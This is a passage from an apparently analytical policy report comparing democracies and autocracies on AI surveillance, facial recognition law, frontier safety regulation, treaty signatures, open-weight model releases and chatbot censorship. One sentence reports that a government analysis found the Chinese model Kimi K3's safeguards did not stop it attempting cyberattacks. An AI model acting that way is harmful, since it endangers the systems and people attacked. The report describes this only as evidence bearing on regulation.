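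Serbia shows that the three outcomes can diverge. It was an electoral democracy in the 2019 index, and it had bought a Huawei system for Belgrade with 1,000 cameras that could recognise faces and licence plates. Serbian commentators warned that the authorities could use it against dissent. In October 2026, weeks before parliamentary elections, researchers found Pegasus on the devices of prominent critics. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) lists a university rector who backed the country's protests and a prosecutor among the confirmed or suspected targets. Pegasus is an Israeli product, so monitoring only the Chinese cameras would have missed the documented spying. Finding Pegasus on a phone does not by itself prove who installed it.

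Larger studies disagree about whether importing AI goes with a decline in democracy. Among 46 weak democracies and autocracies, Beraja and colleagues found that those importing more Chinese AI in years of high unrest had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. They did not claim that the imports caused the decline, and thought it more likely that both resulted from rulers tightening their control. Mature democracies showed no such decline.

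They also found that only 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. These numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

Ünver and Ertan (2024) compared importers of Chinese and American AI from 2010 to 2020. Importing Chinese AI was not associated with democratic backsliding, and the shift towards autocracy that commentators attribute to Chinese AI also appeared among importers of American AI. For most indicators, they also found no significant effect on state capacity.

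These results are closer than they look. Beraja and colleagues also found a decline among weak democracies and autocracies that imported American AI during unrest, with an estimated size that was similar but less certain. The main difference is that Beraja and colleagues counted only imports in years of unrest and kept mature democracies separate, while Ünver and Ertan compared importers more broadly. Both studies suggest that the buyer's politics matter more than the seller's nationality, but neither shows that buying the technology makes a country less free.

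Many governments also get less from the tools than they paid for. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed level over the next few years. A Kenyan smart-city project had barely started after thirteen years. Feldstein quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance systems abroad "thin to nonexistent". Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that even in China, recorded protests have kept rising as surveillance has spread. They argue that China's control also relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, which foreign buyers do not get with the cameras.

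Carrozza and colleagues see the greatest danger in countries that are becoming autocratic, where governments can buy ready-made systems instead of spending decades building them. Buyers of Chinese tools range from Myanmar's military rulers to the governments of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. If Carrozza and colleagues are right, a falling score would be a better warning of repression than a low one. They base their view on cases rather than a statistical test.

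### Legal limits on facial recognition

A government can own facial recognition and still restrict how its police use it. If democracies protect rights, that should be easiest to confirm here, because these limits are written into public law. Öge and Quintin (2025) compared the main approaches in *Global Frameworks for Regulating Facial Recognition Technology and Artificial Intelligence* and found wide differences among democracies.

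| Place | Rules described by Öge and Quintin |
|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act bans real-time use in public spaces, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack |
| United States | No comprehensive federal law; rules vary by state, and San Francisco banned use by its city government in 2019 |
| India | A national system with weak oversight |
| Latin America | Widespread use without clear safeguards |
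| China | Strict rules for private companies, minimal accountability for the state |

Counting facial recognition laws would put China among the strict regulators, although its rules mostly don't restrict the police. If only limits on the state count, all the strict regulators in the comparison are democracies. But India and most of Latin America also hold competitive elections and have no comparable limits, and the European ban is a single law that covers 27 countries.

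A low democracy score may therefore be a fairly good reason to expect no real limit on police use of surveillance, though the evidence is thin because China is the only autocracy in the comparison. A high score doesn't show whether police will face such limits. Within the United States, San Francisco and cities without a ban share the same national score, so it cannot predict which of them will restrict their police.

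Existing rules can also lag behind practice. In July 2025, *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025) reported that police in Delhi were about to expand facial recognition from local operations to the whole city. The Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative, produced a voluntary code on spyware in 2025. According to The Strategist, the code's commitments include clearer conditions for state use and stronger oversight. In September 2025, the SHARE Foundation (2025), a Serbian digital rights group, concluded that no global standard regulated the use of spyware.

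Öge and Quintin also studied how limits on facial recognition come about, using more than 4,000 articles published by five news organisations between 2000 and 2020. Until 2009 the coverage treated the technology mainly as a security tool. Concerns about bias and transparency grew after 2010, and ethical objections dominated from 2017, shortly before San Francisco's ban. American civil liberties groups had raised the same objections in the early 2000s with little effect.

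That sequence fits the view that public debate leads to regulation, but it also shows that a free press and active campaigners can coexist with weak rules for more than a decade. The articles came from the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and three Western news agencies, so the study cannot show whether the same debate would produce limits in countries where journalists are less free. Its coverage also ends in 2020, before the EU passed the AI Act.

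## Safety regulation: declared principles and binding rules

Governments have promised safe and ethical AI far more often than they have required it. For several years after 2017, they mostly adopted *soft law*, documents without legal force such as national strategies, voluntary guidelines and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* describes the arrival of generative AI as the turning point.

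A democracy score might predict what a state declares without predicting what it enforces, or the reverse. Almost all the statistical research concerns declarations.

### Ethics in the first national plans

The closest thing to a direct test covers the earliest plans. Fatima, Desouza and colleagues (2021), in *What explains governments interest in artificial intelligence*, compared 34 national AI plans with political and economic conditions in the countries that wrote them. They used scores from an earlier study, in which three of them had checked each plan for 37 topics and given 1 if a topic appeared and 0 if it did not. The topics are grouped into themes, including algorithmic ethics and AI governance. The scores show how many of these topics a plan covers, but a vague promise counts as much as a detailed one.

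The researchers collected 53 country characteristics, reduced them to 17, and combined those into five factors. The democracy factor combines measures of overall democracy, electoral democracy, citizens' voice and government accountability, free elections, and internet freedom. These five measures are so closely correlated that combining them loses little information. The table shows how each factor correlates with the two kinds of content.

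| Country factor | Ethics content | Governance content |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.205 | 0.213 |
| Effective government | −0.043 | −0.308 |
| Reform orientation | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Political participation | −0.081 | −0.275 |
| Technical environment | −0.284 | −0.253 |

Plans from more democratic countries covered slightly more ethics and governance topics, but democracy accounts for only 4.2 per cent of the variation in ethics content and 4.5 per cent of the variation in governance content. With 34 plans, the 95 per cent interval around either correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.51, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong link, no link or a slightly negative one. None of the ten correlations is statistically significant, which would require a value of about 0.34 in either direction.

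Other factors are more strongly linked than democracy to how many ethics and governance topics countries covered. Countries with a stronger technical environment, meaning better conditions for firms' technology and more public support for research, covered fewer ethics topics. Countries with more effective governments covered fewer governance topics. These links could also be due to chance.

The sample may understate democracy's effect. Countries that had published a plan by January 2020 were mostly democracies, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. A sample with more autocracies might show a stronger correlation. It would also better reflect current adopters, since more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*.

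### A more positive reading of the same plans

Fatima and colleagues nevertheless concluded that highly democratic countries were more likely than others to prioritize ethics and governance, especially if their technology base was weak. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. This method suits cases where no single factor matters everywhere. For example, democracy might lead to ethics rules only in countries without a large technology industry, a pattern that an average across all countries would blur.

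The method first gives each country a degree of membership in sets such as "democratic", from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside). Fatima and colleagues put any country with a democracy score of at least 8 out of 10 fully inside the "democratic" set, so they treated scores of 8 and 9.8 the same. A country's membership in a combination of sets is its lowest membership in any of them. A country that is 0.9 "democratic" and 0.3 "technically weak" is 0.3 "democratic and technically weak".

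Software then compares each country's membership in the combination (*x*) with its membership in the outcome (*y*), using two measures:

Consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

Coverage = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y*

Consistency is high if countries that fit the combination also show the outcome, and coverage is high if the combination accounts for a large share of the countries that show the outcome.

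For ethics content, the method produced three combinations with a joint consistency of 0.81 and a joint coverage of 0.43, which leaves more than half of the emphasis on ethics unexplained. The combination with the highest coverage was high democracy with a weak technical environment. For governance content, coverage was much higher, at 0.78, and the leading combination was democracy with an orientation towards reform.

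These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If most plans discuss an outcome at length, almost any combination of conditions will have high consistency, and Fatima and colleagues do not compare their figures with the consistency an arbitrary combination would have. The five conditions, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations for only 34 countries. The researchers also measured how well the combinations fit the same countries they used to find them, so the results could be overfitted.

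The lists of countries raise another doubt. Nine countries stood out for combining democracy, weak technology and attention to ethics: New Zealand, India, Lithuania, Spain, Serbia, the Czech Republic, Mexico, Italy and Uruguay. In Nord and colleagues' table of regime types for 2025, India, Serbia and Mexico are electoral autocracies. Another twelve countries, including Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and South Korea, had all the favourable political conditions, but their plans contained little on ethics. V-Dem classes all twelve as democracies. The comparison is imperfect because the plans date from before 2021, but the group with less ethics content is, if anything, more democratic.

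Both readings could be partly right. If democracy encourages ethics content mainly in countries with weak technology, the overall correlation would be low, as it is. But the finding would then be little help with frontier AI, because the link disappears in the states with the most advanced developers.

### Industrial results and central control

The relationship with democracy can change direction depending on the outcome measured. Filgueiras used the same kind of method to compare 30 developing countries and found that authoritarian ones did better at developing AI. Leaving out the rich democracies makes it less likely that wealth explains the result. But success in developing AI is different from restraint in using it, and a government can direct money and data into an industry without placing any safety duties on it.

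*Destined for Balance* (Sun and Chen, 2025) tried to explain whether states govern AI from the centre, but left democracy out. It compared the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia. Its measure of centralisation combined counts of national and local AI policies, scores for the involvement of companies, academics and civil society, and the number of open models, datasets and developer communities. The possible explanations it considered were income per person, strength in AI research and development, and the level of ethical risk.

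Rich states tended to spread authority among local governments and companies if their research was strong, and to centralise authority if their research was weak. States with fairly weak research and high ethical risk also tended to centralise it. Income and research strength mattered more than risk.

The study uses three conditions, which allow eight combinations, to explain only eight countries, so it was almost certain to find a tidy explanation for each. Half of the countries are democracies by V-Dem's 2025 classification, and a democracy score would have been easy to add. The score would probably have correlated with the outcome, but partly by construction, since an active civil society and open publication are more common in democracies. The study therefore supports including wealth and research capacity in any test more strongly than it supports leaving democracy out.

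### Strategy texts in 2026

Later work on strategies has mostly grouped them by subject instead of testing whether they vary with regime type. Denford, Dawson and Desouza, who all worked on the 2021 study, rated each strategy high, medium or low on six attributes and grouped countries by those ratings in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (2023).

In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for the LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers analysed the latest AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They wanted to see whether the strategies fall into the three camps that commentators usually describe (innovation-led American, regulation-led European and state-led Chinese). The texts fell into four groups, none of which matched a camp. Germany is in the same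 group as Saudi Arabia, the United States is with Bangladesh and Brazil, and China is with India and Japan.

Antoine and Chalmers did not test democracy, but the article names 36 of the countries, and V-Dem has a 2025 regime type for each.

| Main emphasis of the group | Democracies named | Autocracies named |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, leaning to ethics and regulation | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, New Zealand, South Korea | Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
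| Growth, with climate and data | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States | Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, leaning to the economy and public services | Argentina, Estonia, Greece, Japan, Lithuania, Peru | China, India, Singapore |
| Little on any theme | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi | United Arab Emirates |

Guessing that every country belonged to the growth group would be right for 14 of the 36 countries. The best guess based on regime type, which puts democracies in the growth group and autocracies in China's group, would be right for 15. The article may have singled out surprising members, in which case regime type would match the groups more closely in the full list than in this table.

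A strategy can also be a poor guide to a government's approach. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and note that the legislative recommendations Washington issued in March 2026 would have placed the United States differently. Both documents were official policy, but they served different purposes.

Regional organisations may shape national AI strategies more than regime type does. Faveri and Bhasin compared national strategies with regional ones and found the closest match in the African Union, whose members range from democracies to military dictatorships. EU members agreed with their region's strategy on regulation and economic goals but diverged on principles such as diversity and inclusion, where one might expect a union of democracies to agree most. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language but do little to act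 on it.

### Summit declarations and the European treaty

Support for international declarations differs even less between regimes. UNESCO's 193 member states, which include democracies and dictatorships, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, so adoption doesn't distinguish one government from another.

The AI safety summits drew smaller groups. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". V-Dem's 2025 classification counts 18 of the countries as democracies and 10, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as autocracies. China also signed the 2025 Paris statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. A year later all three endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, along with more than 80 other countries.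 Because the host chooses whom to invite and the text changes from one summit to the next, signatures only partly reflect governments' views.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a better test because it is a treaty and its subject is close to what democracy scores measure. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, shows that 20 states and the EU had signed by October 2026. V-Dem rates 17 of those states, 13 as democracies and four (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine) as electoral autocracies, and no closed autocracy has signed.

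Until the convention takes effect, only Council members, the EU and countries that helped draft the text may sign it, so China's absence does not mean that it refused. The fairest comparison is therefore among Council members outside the EU, all of which could have signed.

| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 8 | 0 |
| Autocracies | 4 | 3 |

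The three countries that have not signed, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Türkiye, are all autocracies. If regime type made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in thirteen. This is modest evidence that democracy predicts willingness to sign, and it comes from countries that share a region and a human rights court. Regime type still adds little to a forecast, because most of the autocracies in the table signed too, so the best guess for any country is that it signed. (The table leaves out Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, which V-Dem does not rate.)

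Signing the convention has required little of governments so far. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and no one else had done so by October. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to take effect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The United States, which signed in September 2024, is still listed as a signatory despite the later change in federal policy.

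Even in force, the convention would let states choose how to deal with companies. Each party would have to either apply the convention's principles to private developers or address the risks from those developers through other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". Coding the convention as a binding safety rule for all its signatories would mean counting duties that do not yet exist and may never apply to developers.

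### Binding rules in late 2026

*The politics of AI governance*, from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes a project on why some governments move from broad principles to concrete commitments. In the meantime, the table gives some idea of the answer through a small comparison of eleven governments, with V-Dem's regime types for 2025.

| Government | Regime type | Main instrument | Duties on frontier developers |
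|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 17 liberal democracies, 9 electoral democracies, 1 electoral autocracy | AI Act, 2024 | Yes, with extra duties for the most powerful models |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | AI promotion law, 2025 | A duty to cooperate with the government, without penalties |
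| Australia | Liberal democracy | National AI Plan, 2025 | None specific to AI |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Existing regulators and voluntary testing | None specific to AI |
| United States (federal) | Electoral democracy | No general AI law | Individual orders only |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | Guidance for each sector | None specific to AI |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | AI law, in force since January 2026 | Only through general rules on AI systems |
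| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Only through general rules on AI systems |
| China | Closed autocracy | Generative AI measures, 2023; labelling rules, 2025 | Yes, mainly on content and security |
| Hong Kong | Closed autocracy | Privacy law and voluntary AI guidance | None specific to AI |

The EU's rules are the most demanding. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15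 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea's law has a similar design but much weaker penalties. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life and set up a system for handling incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Both laws count as binding, but the European one would put far more pressure on a large American company.

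The Japanese government can investigate harm from AI and issue advice, but its 2025 law sets no penalty for ignoring the advice. Britain has an institute that tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. An American executive order directs federal agencies and does not by itself create a duty that a court can enforce against a company. The June 2026 order on reviewing models before release therefore does not count here as a binding safety rule.

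Australia came close to joining the stricter group. According to the AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*, compiled at the University of Zurich, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 and considered a dedicated AI law as one way to enact them. In December 2025 it chose a national plan instead, with an AI safety institute, voluntary standards and updates to existing laws. Australia's regime type did not change during this period, so a forecaster could not have used it to predict which option the government would take.

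Hong Kong, at the other end of the democracy scale, also relies on voluntary guidance. Its 2025 guideline sorts generative AI into unacceptable, high, limited and low risk, much as the AI Act does, but is not legally binding. Its privacy ordinance, however, binds companies that use personal data to train models. Other laws can therefore still apply where there are none specific to AI, both in Hong Kong and in the democracies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) likewise notes that AI-specific instruments often operate alongside general and sectoral law.

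Whether autocracies or democracies regulate AI more depends on which rules are counted. Three of the four autocracies have enforceable rules written for AI, compared with two of the seven democracies. But two democracies and none of the autocracies have an enforceable duty that deals specifically with the dangers of the most capable models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Neither difference is convincing, because with so few governments, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first about one time in five, and the second about two times in five.

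These eleven are also not a random sample. They include governments that passed the best-known AI laws and a few that decided against having one, but most states have done neither. The comparison can show that a high score does not guarantee a binding rule and that a low score does not rule one out, but it cannot reliably estimate how often either kind of regime adopts one.

V-Dem classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy for 2025, but Hungary has one of the strictest AI safety laws in the world because it belongs to the EU. A dataset that gave each member state its own row, instead of one row for the EU, would therefore include an autocracy with strict safety rules.

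Both democracies and autocracies have borrowed from the European model. Kazakhstan's law bans some of the practices that the AI Act bans, such as social scoring, and Vietnam's law, like the AI Act, sorts systems by risk. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024, and Colombia's government proposed one in May 2025, but neither had become law by mid-2025. Both bills would give people affected by AI the right to know when a system is in use, to have its decisions explained, and to contest them. The AI Policy Observatory notes that Brazil's bill goes further than the AI Act on these rights. Democracies that borrow the European structure may tend to add individual rights to it, but two unfinished bills are not enough to establish that.

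### Safety rules and political control

Whether China belongs with the strict regulators depends on the purpose of its rules. Safety rules require developers to prevent harm to people, such as injury, fraud, discrimination or a large-scale attack, while rules for political control require them to prevent speech or organisation that the government dislikes. A classification by legal mechanism alone, such as the one in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, cannot distinguish the two kinds of rule.

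China's generative AI measures protect both individuals and the state. They forbid discrimination, protect personal data and intellectual property, and require companies to handle complaints. They also forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if their service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which suggests that the government's greatest concern is influence over the public. A 2024 technical document that guides these assessments lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content contrary to "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive uses.

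The EU, South Korea, China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan all require labels on at least some AI-generated content. A label can protect a voter from a faked video, but it can also help a censor trace who made it. The text of the rule is much the same in either case, so its use depends on who enforces it and whether a court can stop them. Democracy scores measure these conditions through judicial independence and freedom of expression. They may therefore predict how a government will use a labelling rule better than whether it has one.

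China has also declared concern about the dangers that Western safety researchers worry about most. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Like several democracies, China acknowledges these extreme risks in a voluntary document. China's binding rules on content go further than theirs.

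The accounts based on rulers' survival predicted strict content rules in autocracies, and China fits. Hong Kong fits less well because its AI guidance is voluntary, although other laws there already restrict political speech. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have AI laws that resemble Europe's more than China's. Both governments can censor under older laws, so they do not need to add censorship to the new ones. A study based only on AI laws would miss this and could rate both as rights-respecting regulators.

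### Laws below the national level

The most important American AI safety law is a state law, California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

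A national democracy score does not capture such state laws, just as it does not capture San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. If only US federal law counts, two of the seven democracies in the table have binding safety duties for frontier developers. If state law counts too, three do. None of the four autocracies has such duties, but a difference of three in seven versus none in four would still arise by chance about one time in five.

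California is also evidence against the theory that governments avoid regulating large AI companies based in their territory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there, and the state regulated them before the federal government did. The theory may still explain why the state's law mainly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, without requiring a licence or the regulator's approval before release.

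State and local governments had been active long before that. *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation* (Sloane and Wüllhorst, 2025) covers 129 AI rules proposed or enacted in Europe, the United States and Canada between July 2016 and October 2023. It excludes agencies' internal rules and laws that mention AI only in passing.

| Level of government | Share of the 129 rules |
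|---|---|
| Local | 22% |
| State | 53% |
| National | 23% |
| Transnational | 2% |

Three-quarters of the rules came from below the national level. This partly reflects the choice of sources, since 116 of the 129 were American and several sources track only American legislation. The collection also includes failed bills, so it measures legislative activity better than it measures law in force.

Sloane and Wüllhorst found that towns often copied one another's wording, so local rules are not independent decisions either. Oakland, Berkeley, Davis and Santa Clara County in California all require a policy on the use of surveillance technology and an annual report about it. Eight of the local rules came from Massachusetts and seven from the San Francisco Bay Area. Counting each rule as separate evidence would be a smaller version of the mistake of counting the AI Act 27 times, once for each EU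 member state.

Autocracies have local AI laws too. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI regulations in 2022, before China's national rules on generative AI, mainly to promote the industry. Chinese cities act within limits that Beijing sets and can change, while the White House has had to fight California over the state's authority to regulate. How far a state or city can depart from national policy depends on the country's constitution as well as its level of democracy. V-Dem classifies France and Japan as liberal democracies, but no French region or Japanese prefecture has the lawmaking powers that let California write SB 53.

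## Openness: published models, access and official transparency

A government can be open about AI in one respect and closed in another. China lets its companies publish some of the world's best models for anyone to download, but it blocks ChatGPT. Democracy scores might therefore relate differently to a state's policy on model weights, its people's access to AI services and its disclosure of official AI use.

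### Where the best downloadable models come from

In early December 2026 the strongest downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's newly released Ergo, was about six months behind. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October.

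| Model | Country | Regime type, 2025 | Freedom in the World, 2024 | Press-freedom score, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Closed autocracy | 9 | 15 |
| Ergo | United States | Electoral democracy | 84 | 65 |
| Large 4 | France | Liberal democracy | 89 | 77 |

Both scores mainly describe 2024, before the releases. Someone who expected the freest of the three countries to publish the best open model would have picked France.

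Three countries are too few to show that autocracy favours open models either. The United States produces several others, including Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). But the Chinese lead extends beyond benchmarks to use. In October, Chinese models were the three most heavily used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

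### Who decides to publish

A democracy score describes a country, but the table records decisions by companies, and companies in the same country often make opposite ones. In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, while Amazon published Ergo. In China, ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release weights in full and managers who wanted the revenue from selling access.

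Zhipu, another Chinese developer, kept its 2024 flagship closed but changed its policy after DeepSeek released R1. Li Zixuan, one of its directors, said that publishing a model makes a company famous and brings in business later, and that American customers would not pay a Chinese company for access to a closed model. Commercial position explains these choices fairly well, because a company with the best model can charge for access, while a less trusted rival may gain more by giving its model away.

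A state can encourage, tolerate or forbid the publication of models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* attributes a substantial part, but not all, of the success of China's open models to the government, and finds no guarantee that government support will last. A fair test of democracy scores would therefore compare states' rules on publishing models, not the number or quality of the models. On that measure China, the United States and the EU look much alike, since none has a general ban on publishing the weights of advanced models.

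### Official policy in China, the United States and the EU

China's leaders are the most vocal in encouraging the publication of AI models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026).

Chinese developers publish model weights even though their government prizes control and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Cheung and Wang explain this mainly by a shortage of computing power, which American chip controls have made worse. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China has only 5 per cent of America's computing power, though the figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* imply about a fifth. Publishing lets developers around the world improve Chinese models for free, and lets Chinese chipmakers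 tune their chips to those models. It also allows ministries, banks and the armed forces to run models offline on secret data, with no foreign supplier who could cut them off, and it wins influence in poorer countries that cannot build their own models.

Most of these reasons would apply equally to a democracy that was short of chips and feared depending on foreigners. French officials expressed this fear when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June.

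Beijing may reverse course. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The law professor Chen Bing proposed at a May roundtable, convened by a branch of China's Supreme People's Court, that developers of basic open models file a notice, that developers of frontier models face security assessments and export controls, and that the most sensitive models in principle stay closed.

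None of this was law by August. Heads of Chinese laboratories reported no official pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* cites an American and British government analysis which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and notes that such risks had evidently not prevented open release. If Beijing adopts tiers, China will have moved from encouraging publication to restricting it while its democracy score stayed near the bottom of the scale.

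American policy depends on who made the model. In August the White House gave AI companies a framework for voluntary testing before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") that the framework initially covers only closed models with the strongest hacking abilities. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September.

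The clearest case against Chinese models is in a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). The chairs had questioned Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They also accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and Beijing of seeking to make other countries dependent. They compared the situation to Huawei's equipment in American phone networks, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove.

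*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. So the chairs object to the models' origin and want more open weights from American companies. Their evidence is partly classified, so outsiders cannot check all of it. The companies describe their use in milder terms. Airbnb, for example, says it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers.

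By late November the administration had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted the models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that a ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights. An American government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

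The EU's rules depend on a model's risk, regardless of its origin. The AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which may include Mistral's Large 4 because of its size.

These policies match each government's position in the AI industry better than its regime type. China publishes models to make up for what it lacks, and the United States favours open models that help its own companies. This evidence comes from cases in three jurisdictions, which are too few for a statistical test.

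### Rules that make AI censor

Democracy scores should be better at predicting people's access to AI services, since most of them include freedom of expression. The best comparative source is Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, which scores internet freedom from 0 to 100 on 21 questions. The latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), covers 38 countries from June 2025 to May 2026. Estonia scored highest, and China, Iran and Myanmar scored lowest. The United States scored 73, the same as a year earlier.

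A simple comparison of *Freedom in the World* with these scores would not be an independent test. Freedom House produces both, and both cover online speech, so much of any correlation would come from that overlap. Each country's total also combines internet shutdowns, arrests and blocked websites, so it does not measure AI rules separately. Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries for this edition and chose the remaining countries to show a range of conditions, so they are not a random sample.

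Some rules, such as China's content rules, restrict what a chatbot may answer. Others require or encourage online platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023), an edition of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, found such laws in at least 21 countries. Governments can also influence what people read by funding chatbots. *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025) warned that official investment in domestic AI will shape how people use such tools.

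Vesteinsson describes narrower laws from the past year. In February 2026, India, an electoral autocracy, required platforms to label AI-generated content. The same rules cut the time platforms have to remove anything the authorities flag from 36 hours to three. In Mexico, another electoral autocracy, the state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026, state authorities used the law to detain two online journalists who had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated.

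By contrast, Britain extended its law on non-consensual sexual imagery to AI tools, and Australia applied its age checks for under-16s to AI "companions". In these four cases, only the autocracies' laws gave officials new power over political speech. This fits the usual expectation, but Vesteinsson picked the examples to illustrate trends, and an arrest by one Mexican state is weak evidence about a national score.

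### Blocked chatbots and banned apps

Iran is the most extreme case of lost access. After the American and Israeli attack in February 2026, the government cut most Iranians off from the internet, including foreign AI services, for about 88 days. By May, telecoms companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

Democracies have restricted particular chatbots too, most often the app through which DeepSeek offers its model.

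| Government | Service and date | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | ChatGPT, since its launch | Blocks the public's access | Foreign services must comply with Chinese law |
| Italy | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data; the service returned after about a month | Privacy, and no age checks |
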